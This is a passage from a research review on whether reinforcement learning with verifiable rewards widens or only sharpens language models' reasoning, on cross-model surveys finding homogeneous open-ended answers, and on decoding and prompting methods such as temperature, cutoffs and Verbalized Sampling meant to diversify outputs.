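The model does far better with one attempt than it did before training, but worse with four or more. It still uses strategy B in one run in a hundred, so the difference nearly disappears after a thousand runs.

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) turned this idea into a theorem. In Liu's model, a policy is a set of weights on strategies, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training follows the exponential tilt described earlier, with a strategy's average success across all problems as its reward. If each strategy can solve at least one problem that no other strategy can, then every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. This is because the weights add up to one, so when one strategy gains weight,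 another must lose some, and the success rate falls on the problems that only the losing strategy can solve.

Training can lower the success rate on some problem without making the curves cross. At very large k, nearly all the remaining failures come from the problems with the lowest success rates, so the curves must cross if training makes the hardest problems even harder. Liu proves that this happens under a second assumption, that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems.

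Without these assumptions, the conclusions can fail. One of Liu's counterexamples has three strategies, each the best on one problem, but the third is nearly as good as the others everywhere:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Strategy B | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Strategy C | 96% | 96% | 100% |

A model that uses A, B and C in 54%, 36% and 10% of runs solves the three problems 96%, 94% and 55% of the time. If it switches entirely to C, its success rate stays at 96% on the first problem and rises to 96% on the second and 100% on the third.

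The second assumption can fail too. Suppose that, in the first example, A alone can solve 80% of the problems, B alone can solve 10%, and A solves the remaining 10% once in a hundred tries. The 99/1 model then leads the base model at one run (79% to 45%), trails it at ten (82% to 90%) and leads again at 300 (99% to 98%). A study that stopped at k = 10 or k = 100 would report that the base model had overtaken the trained one and would miss the later reversal.

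Liu also shows that the loss depends on strategies being shared between problems. If a model could learn a separate policy for each problem, idealised training would never lower its success rate on any of them. A real model uses the same weights for all problems, so a habit that helps on most of them can carry over to problems where it lowers the success rate.

According to Liu, the theorem shows that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This conclusion is too strong, because Liu assumes that the strategies and their success rates never change. Real training could teach a model a new method or make it more reliable at an old one. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% would cut the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from 709 to about 24. Coverage would rise at every k without any new strategy. The theorem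 explains how a crossing can arise, but experiments are needed to test whether training also improves the strategies.

### Training that raises coverage at large k

Several experiments have found gains that last beyond the first few attempts. For example, *ProRL* (2025), as Liu summarises it, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. Yue and colleagues found that longer training made coverage worse, so duration alone can't determine the outcome.

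The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on when it begins. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints from the middle of pre-training. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it.

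Bansal and colleagues infer that sharpening is a side effect of the supervised stage. They argue that a model that has already studied solutions to the same questions can only refine them, whereas one that hasn't must find its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' comparison had skipped supervised fine-tuning and still fell behind. The two results may be compatible simply because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 samples, and many of the earlier crossings appeared only with more samples. A checkpoint that solves 2% of school problems per attempt also has much more to learn than a finished base model.

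Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems, and a model four times as large didn't gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pre-training helped. Supervised fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per problem, instead of one, also beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, so the model gained more coverage from varied examples written by others than from its own attempts.

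The training algorithm also seems to matter. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make many randomly altered copies of a model's weights, score each copy's answers, and move the weights towards the copies that did best. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and tested them on it and other benchmarks. GRPO left the models below their starting point on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised both measures on average, with a smaller gain in single-attempt accuracy. Both methods used the same kind of reward, so a verifiable reward doesn't by itself reduce coverage.

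#### Practice at the edge, with a teacher

The largest gain comes from a method that combines practice with help. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, and problems just beyond a model's reach are likely to fail every time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make these problems useful in three rounds of training. In each round they:

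- sampled the current model 256 times per problem to find out which problems it solved easily, rarely or never
- had a teacher model write full solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit, and fine-tuned the model on them
- applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. There were 538 cases in which a starting model had failed 256 times on a test problem, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The trained models also failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

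Cai and colleagues' results can't show how much of this is due to the teacher, because they didn't report a run that used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, or the same curriculum without the solutions. There is reason to suspect that the teacher's share is large. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k they tested, and they concluded that such distillation, unlike RLVR, adds new ways of reasoning. Cai and colleagues used only 60 to 103 solutions per model over the three rounds, far fewer than distillation usually takes, but a small number of examples can have a large effect. In the steerability experiments described earlier, a short round of fine-tuning brought back abilities that had seemed lost.

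The low starting scores are another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 on the first attempt in this study and 34.5% in Yue and colleagues'. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to reason, solved only 15.2%. A tight limit on answer length or trouble with the required format could explain these scores. Training might then raise coverage partly by teaching the models to finish their answers and format them correctly, which is useful but isn't new reasoning.

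The average for ordinary RLVR also combines very different results. Ordinary RLVR lowered the Llama model's pass@256 by 10 to 18 points on each test set but raised Qwen3-8B's by 5 to 24 points. On two of the three sets, Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary RLVR than with the curriculum. At least three of the five starting models had already been through post-training, so these figures show the effect of further training, and only partly the effect of training a base model.

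### Sharpening without training

If RLVR only sharpens, it should be possible to get the same benefit by sharpening the base model directly. Karan and Du proposed a way to do this in 2025, called power sampling. It draws whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power α, usually 4:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. A temperature of 1/α raises probabilities to the same power, but it does so one token at a time and ignores what follows. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. The second has probability 0.4 and only one continuation:

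| Method | First opening | Second opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Power sampling favours the opening that leads to the most probable complete answer, whereas low temperature favours the opening that is more probable at that step. If a model tends to be right when one continuation is much more probable than the others, power sampling could improve its reasoning without any reward.

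Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so samplers approximate the distribution. Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites blocks of a draft and accepts or rejects each rewrite based on the probabilities of the two versions. They reported results close to GRPO's on MATH500.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the available samplers don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation. At high α, Karan and Du's method accepted almost any rewrite that was more probable than the current answer and otherwise got stuck. A newer method, Power-SMC, develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run, its 64 answers ended up with only six distinct beginnings.

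Simpler methods recovered much of the gain. The table shows single-answer accuracy for the Qwen2.5-7B base model:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best of several low-temperature answers, by average token probability | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. This beat every other method on the instruction-tuned Qwen model (78.4% on MATH500, against 75.4% for low temperature), but did worse than Power-SMC on another model. It failed on the Qwen base model, which learned to give uselessly short answers because short texts have higher probabilities than long ones. The samplers avoid this problem only because they don't sample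 accurately from the power distribution.

Surprisingly, mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's coverage at large k, although stronger sharpening reduced it. To see how this can happen, suppose a correct solution has probability 1% and the other 99% is spread evenly over 990 garbled answers. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling raises the correct solution to about 9%, and its chance of appearing in ten runs from 10% to 62%. A test at k = 10 would show a large expansion even though the distribution contains no new solutions. A rise in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything it couldn't produce before.

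Power sampling also tests only one meaning of "sharpening". It strengthens the base model's most probable outputs, right or wrong, while RLVR strengthens outputs that pass the verifier, which may have been rare. If power sampling falls short of RLVR, the gap could come from new ability or from existing ability that was not reflected in the base model's most probable outputs.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

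Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared these explanations using Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy they trained with GRPO. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Power sampling gave no consistent gain over greedy decoding on the AIME problems they tried. On the easier MATH500, it recovered about 18% of the improvement from training for this pair, and 19% and 27% for two other pairs of models.

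They then had the base model generate text, but used the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model sampled as usual everywhere else. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

The first word borrowed from the trained model was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no further replacements, recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added more than that, but they are hard to reduce to a rule. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of them were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model often pauses with "Wait" to check its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at likely places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. When the base model began with "Alright" but used its own most probable token at the points of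 disagreement, it reached only 14.7%. The improvement came mostly from the particular choice the trained model made in each context.

The hybrid also kept more variety than the trained model. The table shows the share of the 120 problems solved within k attempts:

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

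As in the earlier studies, the trained model no longer leads the base model at k = 256. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with a mix that matched the hybrid's single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5%. Each hybrid answer needs both models at every step, so the same number of attempts takes more compute than with either model alone.

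This weakens the case that a gain in accuracy has to reduce coverage. The trained model had learned useful choices, and the hybrid kept most of their benefit while being less narrow than the trained model. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown reasoning that the base model could never produce. The hybrid also has its own output distribution, so its coverage doesn't measure the coverage of either model alone.

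The 4% also doesn't establish that the two models are nearly the same. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model. None of these was the base model's first choice, so the base model gave each a probability of at most one half. Its chance of choosing all 250 itself is therefore below 1 in 10⁷⁵. Most of them only changed the wording, and a correct solution doesn't need that exact text, but neither the 4% nor this probability measures how often the base model would have found an equivalent solution.

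### What "the base model could already do it" means

With unlimited samples, the statement is nearly always true. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and make their claim nontrivial by basing it on budgets of up to 1,024 samples.

The verdict then depends on the budget. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100:

| Attempts allowed | Solved before training | Solved after training |
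|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

This hundredfold rise in the success rate looks like expansion with a hundred attempts and like sharpening with a hundred thousand, though the change in the model is the same. Sharpening and expansion are therefore better understood as descriptions of a change relative to a stated number of attempts, k, than as two different effects of training.

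Failing to solve a problem within the sampling budget also doesn't show that a model can't solve it. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 31% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts and 62% within 256, so the larger budget let it solve nearly half of the problems it had failed at 16. Even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1.2%. The prompt also affects the results. The single word "Alright" raised the base model's coverage at 16 attempts from 30% to 35%, so a base model tested with a bare question may seem less capable than it is.

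The most important sampling budget is the number of attempts the model makes during training, since a solution that never appears can't earn a reward. With groups of eight attempts, a solution with probability 1 in 10,000 turns up in about one group in 1,250, and a long training run might include that many groups on the same problem. A solution with probability one in a billion would take about 125 million groups. If "the base model could already do it" means that the solution would appear within the training budget, the claim is substantive, because we can use it to predict which solutions training can pick up without help.

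This limit can itself move during training. Practice on easier problems may make individual steps more reliable, so the model can then solve harder problems that use the same steps. A teacher's solution can move the limit more directly, by making an answer likely enough for the model to produce it and for training to reinforce it. Experiments that compare coverage only at the first and last checkpoints can't distinguish these routes. Comparing the solutions themselves, as the ModeBench experiments did, would show more.

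## Surveys of open-ended answers across many models

Requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" have no answer key, so researchers can't calculate coverage for them. They can instead give the same requests to many models and compare the answers, both between runs of one model and between models.

### Fifty answers to each of a hundred requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known survey of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*. They searched logs of chatbot conversations for requests that allow many good answers, and found about 26,000. They then gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

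The survey compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

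The survey's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and saw a large group of river metaphors and a smaller group of weaver metaphors.

They also tested whether automatic scorers give similar scores to equally good answers. Preference tuning often uses such scores as rewards and can greatly magnify small differences between them. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less well when the comparison was limited to answers of similar quality, or to answers on which people disagreed.

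Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.2 points. If the true quality of the answers varies by 0.5 points (one standard deviation), a judge that scores it exactly will have a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages. If the true quality varies by only 0.1 points, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.45. So the lower correlations don't establish that the scorers are worse at judging answers of similar quality.

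### The re-examination

*Artificial Hivemind* won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington (2026). In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged several of its conclusions in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

They repeated the time example with 15 newer models, 50 runs each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. They did the same with the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%:

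| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Both sets of answers have one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones, with no second large group. The two-dimensional plot was misleading partly because two dimensions capture only 25 to 41% of the variation in the newer models' embeddings. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

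The correction does not make the models look more original, since one dominant image is less variety than two. It matters for repeated sampling because it shows that alternatives appear under the ordinary prompt. But we can't tell from a pooled share how often any particular model gives them. The 4.5% for thieves could mean that every model uses the image about once in 22 runs, or that two of the 43 models always use it and the rest never do. In the newer data, much of the tail came from five models that sometimes replied with a list of metaphors.

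#### A stricter test of similarity

The second criticism is that a similarity above the 0.8 threshold is poor evidence that two answers express the same idea. Answers to different requests are a very weak baseline because they share no topic or format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When they used a model's labels to identify the ideas, the median similarity of such pairs was 0.70, and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8. When they clustered the embeddings instead, the median was 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8.

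Even so, the original survey's figure for answers above 0.8 was 61%, two to three times as high, so some real repetition probably remains. The comparison is rough because the 61% comes from a run with a different decoding rule and seems to count the average similarity of each set of 50 answers, not individual pairs.

Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. The number would be 1 if every model had its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. This statistic also lacks a reference point, because nobody knows what number 25 truly different writers would produce.

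#### Whether only training can help

The original version of the survey tested one decoding rule, min-p, which is meant to make answers more varied. Much of the similarity remained, and the survey concluded that solutions were needed "at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one decoding rule gives little evidence about other ways of using a model, and that the survey hadn't tested any change to training either.

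They then tried five other wordings of the metaphor request on all 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. All five spread the embeddings out on most measures. Among the answers that a model could assign to an idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective wordings.

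This is good evidence that a prompt can change the survey's measurements, but weaker evidence that it produces more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39 and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were still good.

An October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* softens the disputed claims. It describes the two groups as regions in a plot, calls the comparison with different requests only a reference for the scale, and presents training as one part of a broader approach. It doesn't mention the critique, and the team does not appear to have published a separate reply.

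### One-word answers from 105 models

With one-word answers, researchers can count exact matches and don't need embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered each request eight times. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol and came from more than twenty developers.

"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When Parikh asked the models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Oak was just as common when the models could reply at any length, so the one-word rule doesn't explain the agreement on trees.

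The models often agreed on the second choice too. Of the answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. When asked for something less obvious, the models converged on different answers. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but durian and rambutan accounted for 78% of the answers.

The most common answer was also the category's most frequent word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories, which suggests that the models don't just repeat the most frequent word in their training text. For example, "potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet carrots made up 92% of the vegetables and potatoes less than 1%.

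Default settings contribute to the agreement. Parikh could switch off reasoning for 25 models, and 22 of them gave answers that were more common among the other models with reasoning on than with it off.

### Why the surveys need a human baseline

Agreement between models isn't necessarily a fault. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and most people asked for a metaphor for time might also choose a river. Researchers need to know how much people's answers vary before they can say that models' answers are unusually narrow.

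For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers of US students in a study from around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students, for example, named oak as their first tree. The difference remained when just one answer was counted per model. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the most common answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'.

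Countries were the clearest exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, their own country, but the models named it twice in 820 answers. Most of the models' other answers were Japan, France or Canada. People who share a background can therefore give more uniform answers than the models do. The two tasks weren't quite the same, though, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave one word.

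Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and models the same creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different developer. Individually, the models' answers scored about as high for originality as the people's. As a group, they were much more alike. The table shows the average distance between the embeddings of two respondents' answers:

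| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The form of the answers could account for part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers in the first task, the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14, but it was still large and statistically significant.

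Good human baselines are becoming harder to collect because paid participants may use a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot because they suspected that models had written most of the answers. Wenger and Kenett excluded 12 of their 114 participants as possible bots. They compared the rest with people earlier researchers had tested in person and found broadly similar variety. Even a good baseline describes the range of a group, as in the puzzle experiments, and not the range of one person.

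### When research ideas run out

Similar answers are a practical problem for anyone who generates thousands of ideas to find a few excellent ones. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an early attempt in which a model generated 4,000 ideas for each of several research topics. After the researchers discarded every idea whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, only 200 of the 4,000 remained. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the number of distinct ideas hardly grew.

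The result is now more than two years old, and the measure exaggerates how quickly ideas run out. An idea counts as new only if it differs from all earlier ones, so the risk of a false match grows with the collection. If a new idea had a 1% chance of a false match with each earlier idea, and these chances were independent, it would have an 87% chance of being rejected after 200 ideas. The count of distinct ideas would level off even if the model never repeated itself. The threshold's error rate is unknown, but the metaphor study found pairs of different ideas that scored above 0.8 (with another embedding model), which suggests that the rate isn't negligible.

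Later work supports the same conclusion but does not settle how large the effect is. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises a study which found that each additional AI-written essay contributed fewer new ideas than each additional human-written one, and that the gap widened as the collection grew. The product ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) came from an early version of GPT-4 whose prompt could hold only about 80 of them. Once the first ideas dropped out of the prompt, later ones could become increasingly redundant, so the researchers gave the model summaries of its earlier ideas.

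Newer comparisons include human ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) matched 11,683 ideas from published papers with ideas that models generated from the same earlier literature. Every model produced a mix of idea types far from the human mix. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the first idea from each person or run, so the results could not be due to ideas running out. People's first ideas were more varied than the models', and the gap roughly doubled with the newer gpt-5.6-sol. A long run of similar ideas can therefore start from an already narrow range.

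### Why switching models may not help

When one model keeps giving the same ideas, adding a second model helps if it is more likely to give the answers that the first one rarely gives. Suppose the first model has a 0.1% chance of producing a particular unusual idea on each run. A thousand runs then have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. If the second model also has a 0.1% chance per run, splitting the thousand runs evenly between the two leaves the overall chance at 63%. If the second model has a 1% chance per run, its 500 runs alone raise the overall chance above 99%.

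The runs are independent in both cases, but two models that learned from much the same text can favour the same answers and neglect the same alternatives. Their agreement is then weak evidence that an answer is right or especially good, because both may have picked it up from that text. The models' shared defaults on logic puzzles point to the same problem.

Models from different developers seem to differ about as much as models from the same developer. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models with models from separate developers. The average distance between answers about creative uses for objects was 0.441 within the Llama family and 0.445 between developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital or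 technological ones.

Some models depart from the common answers. In Parikh's census, 32% of the answers from Microsoft's phi-4 were words that no other model gave. Some were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, but most in a small sample were valid. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the most common choice across the models was cheddar. A model that always repeats itself can therefore still add an answer if its default differs from the other models'.

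It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. For creative uses of objects, the average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study drew one answer per model for each request and did not control for length, so part of the fall might reflect a format that newer models share. The one-word census, where format matters little, found no general trend once it compared models of the same tier. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, but several recent Claude models moved away from them.

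### From how common to why

A survey can show how common a default answer is under given prompts and settings, but not what the models would say if asked differently. In the census, "orange" made up 3 of 828 answers to "Name a fruit", but the same models would surely name it if asked for a citrus fruit. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, adding ordinary personas to the prompt made the models' first ideas slightly more varied than people's on one measure.

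A survey of finished models cannot identify why they are similar, because several possible causes would produce the same pattern. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web text (such as the Common Crawl archive), similar architectures, the same next-token objective and overlapping post-training methods. Jiang and colleagues add that developers may train on text written by other models.

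Checkpoints narrow the possibilities. Parikh gave the 96 requests to open models after each stage of training and measured how often they gave the most common answer of the 105 surveyed models:

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest step came with SFT in all three, partly because the base models often failed to answer the question. To get around this, Parikh looked at the probabilities that each base model gave to about six leading answers per category. The most common answer already ranked first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. So the base models largely had the preference already, and SFT made it visible.

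By contrast, the larger Olmo base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The SFT data included a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This suggests that the model learned the answer from those examples, but nobody has retrained it without them to see whether the word disappears.

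In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) ran experiments closer to what is needed. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the five test topics. The model still favoured a particular image for each of four topics, so the examples can't have supplied those images.

The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48 and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12%. The model did not adopt metaphors about food at all. After training on "Time is a sandwich", it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

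Fine-tuning can introduce a new default, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify existing ones. In their own further test, the model did learn the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Existing preferences evidently make some defaults much easier to teach than others.

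## Trials of prompts, decoding and training meant to widen answers

Someone who wants more varied answers can change the rule that selects tokens (decoding), change the prompt or retrain the model. Decoding is the easiest to change for anyone who runs the model, but changing it has helped the least.

### Why temperature and cutoffs fall short

A decoding rule uses only the token probabilities, so it can widen a model's answers safely only if those probabilities separate valid tokens from invalid ones. A token is valid if it can still lead to an acceptable answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied two ways in which this separation fails. A model has poor order calibration if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. It has poor shape calibration if it concentrates probability on a few valid tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail of mostly invalid ones.

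To test the order, they took a partly written answer, tried many next tokens, and let the model complete each version greedily. Another model judged the completed texts, and a token counted as valid if its completion was good enough. On a story task with Qwen3.5-35B, valid tokens were scattered far down the ranking among invalid ones. Valid tokens kept appearing as the cutoff moved down to rank 80,000, but many invalid ones came in from the start.

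The researchers describe a cutoff by its precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. A stricter cutoff has higher precision but lower recall. Larger models had only a slightly better trade-off.

Small losses at each step multiply over a long answer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the valid answers remain reachable. A looser cutoff keeps more of them but lets in more errors, as these invented numbers show:

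| Cutoff | Precision per step | Recall per step | Answers that are valid | Valid answers still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 90% | 82% | 12% |
| Loose | 95% | 98% | 36% | 67% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that when many steps have such a trade-off, any cutoff rule that keeps answers valid loses an exponentially growing share of the alternatives. Their definition of whole-answer precision assumes that the rule gives every kept token equal probability. Real models usually give valid tokens more probability, so a loose cutoff would do better in practice than in the table. The remaining 12% of texts could also contain most of the ideas, since many valid texts are rewordings of one another.

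But another of their experiments suggests that some real variety is lost. They sampled the first two tokens of each answer only from tokens judged valid, whatever their rank, then let the model continue normally. The average distance between the answers' embeddings was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The results varied widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

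Raising the temperature runs into the shape problem. Suppose a model gives one valid token 90% of the probability and ten valid alternatives 0.9% each, and spreads the last 1% over 100,000 invalid tokens:

| Temperature | Favourite | Ten valid alternatives | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 16% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 12% | 61% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

The favourite loses probability as intended, but most of that probability goes to the invalid tokens because there are so many of them. The valid alternatives gain a little at first and then lose it again.

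Even a perfect ranking wouldn't solve this. Suppose two tokens are valid at each of 20 steps, and each token in the ranking is a tenth as probable as the one above it. The valid tokens, ranked first and second, then have probabilities of 90% and 9%, and about 82% of complete answers are valid. There are about a million valid answers, but their effective number is only 37. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that temperature alone can't avoid this kind of loss when probabilities fall by a constant factor from rank to rank, a pattern they treat as a convenient approximation of real models.

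The ranking isn't always poor, though. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, the researchers tested a cutoff rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With a suitable temperature, the model's answers were all valid and evenly spread, so it must have ranked the valid tokens first. Ordinary cutoffs did worse only because they kept too many or too few tokens. For random digits, even the rule given the correct number didn't work well.

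### Asking for several answers at once

A new prompt can change the ranking of answers. The best-known prompt for widening answers is Verbalized Sampling, by Zhang and colleagues, whose account of raters' preference for familiar text appears earlier in this report. The standard version tells the model to write five responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its low-probability end.

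They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked for. A request for one joke therefore produces the most typical joke, while a request for jokes with probabilities should produce a typical range, closer to what the model learned before tuning. To check this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. The probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of web text. Such a range is realistic rather than even, since some states appear in text far more often than others.

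Zhang and colleagues compared 30 responses per prompt from each method for poems, stories and jokes. Measured by embeddings, the responses from Verbalized Sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from separate requests. The gain in variety was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for smaller models from the same families.

The method also helped on less literary tasks:

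- On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, it found more of the correct answers, and nearly everything it returned was still correct.
- In simulated conversations about giving to charity, it brought the amounts donated closer to those of real people.
- Small models fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics questions written this way averaged 36.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 30.6% when the questions came from separate requests.

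The standard prompt lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. Two longer versions, one with reasoning first and one spread over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Quality also fell when a single reply had to contain too many responses, so the researchers usually asked for only five.

### How a list differs from repeated runs

When a model writes a list, it conditions each item on the earlier ones, so the second answer has probability p(y₂ | x, y₁) instead of p(y₂ | x), as it would in a separate run. After writing "Valparaíso", the model is unlikely to write it again, so other cities become more likely.

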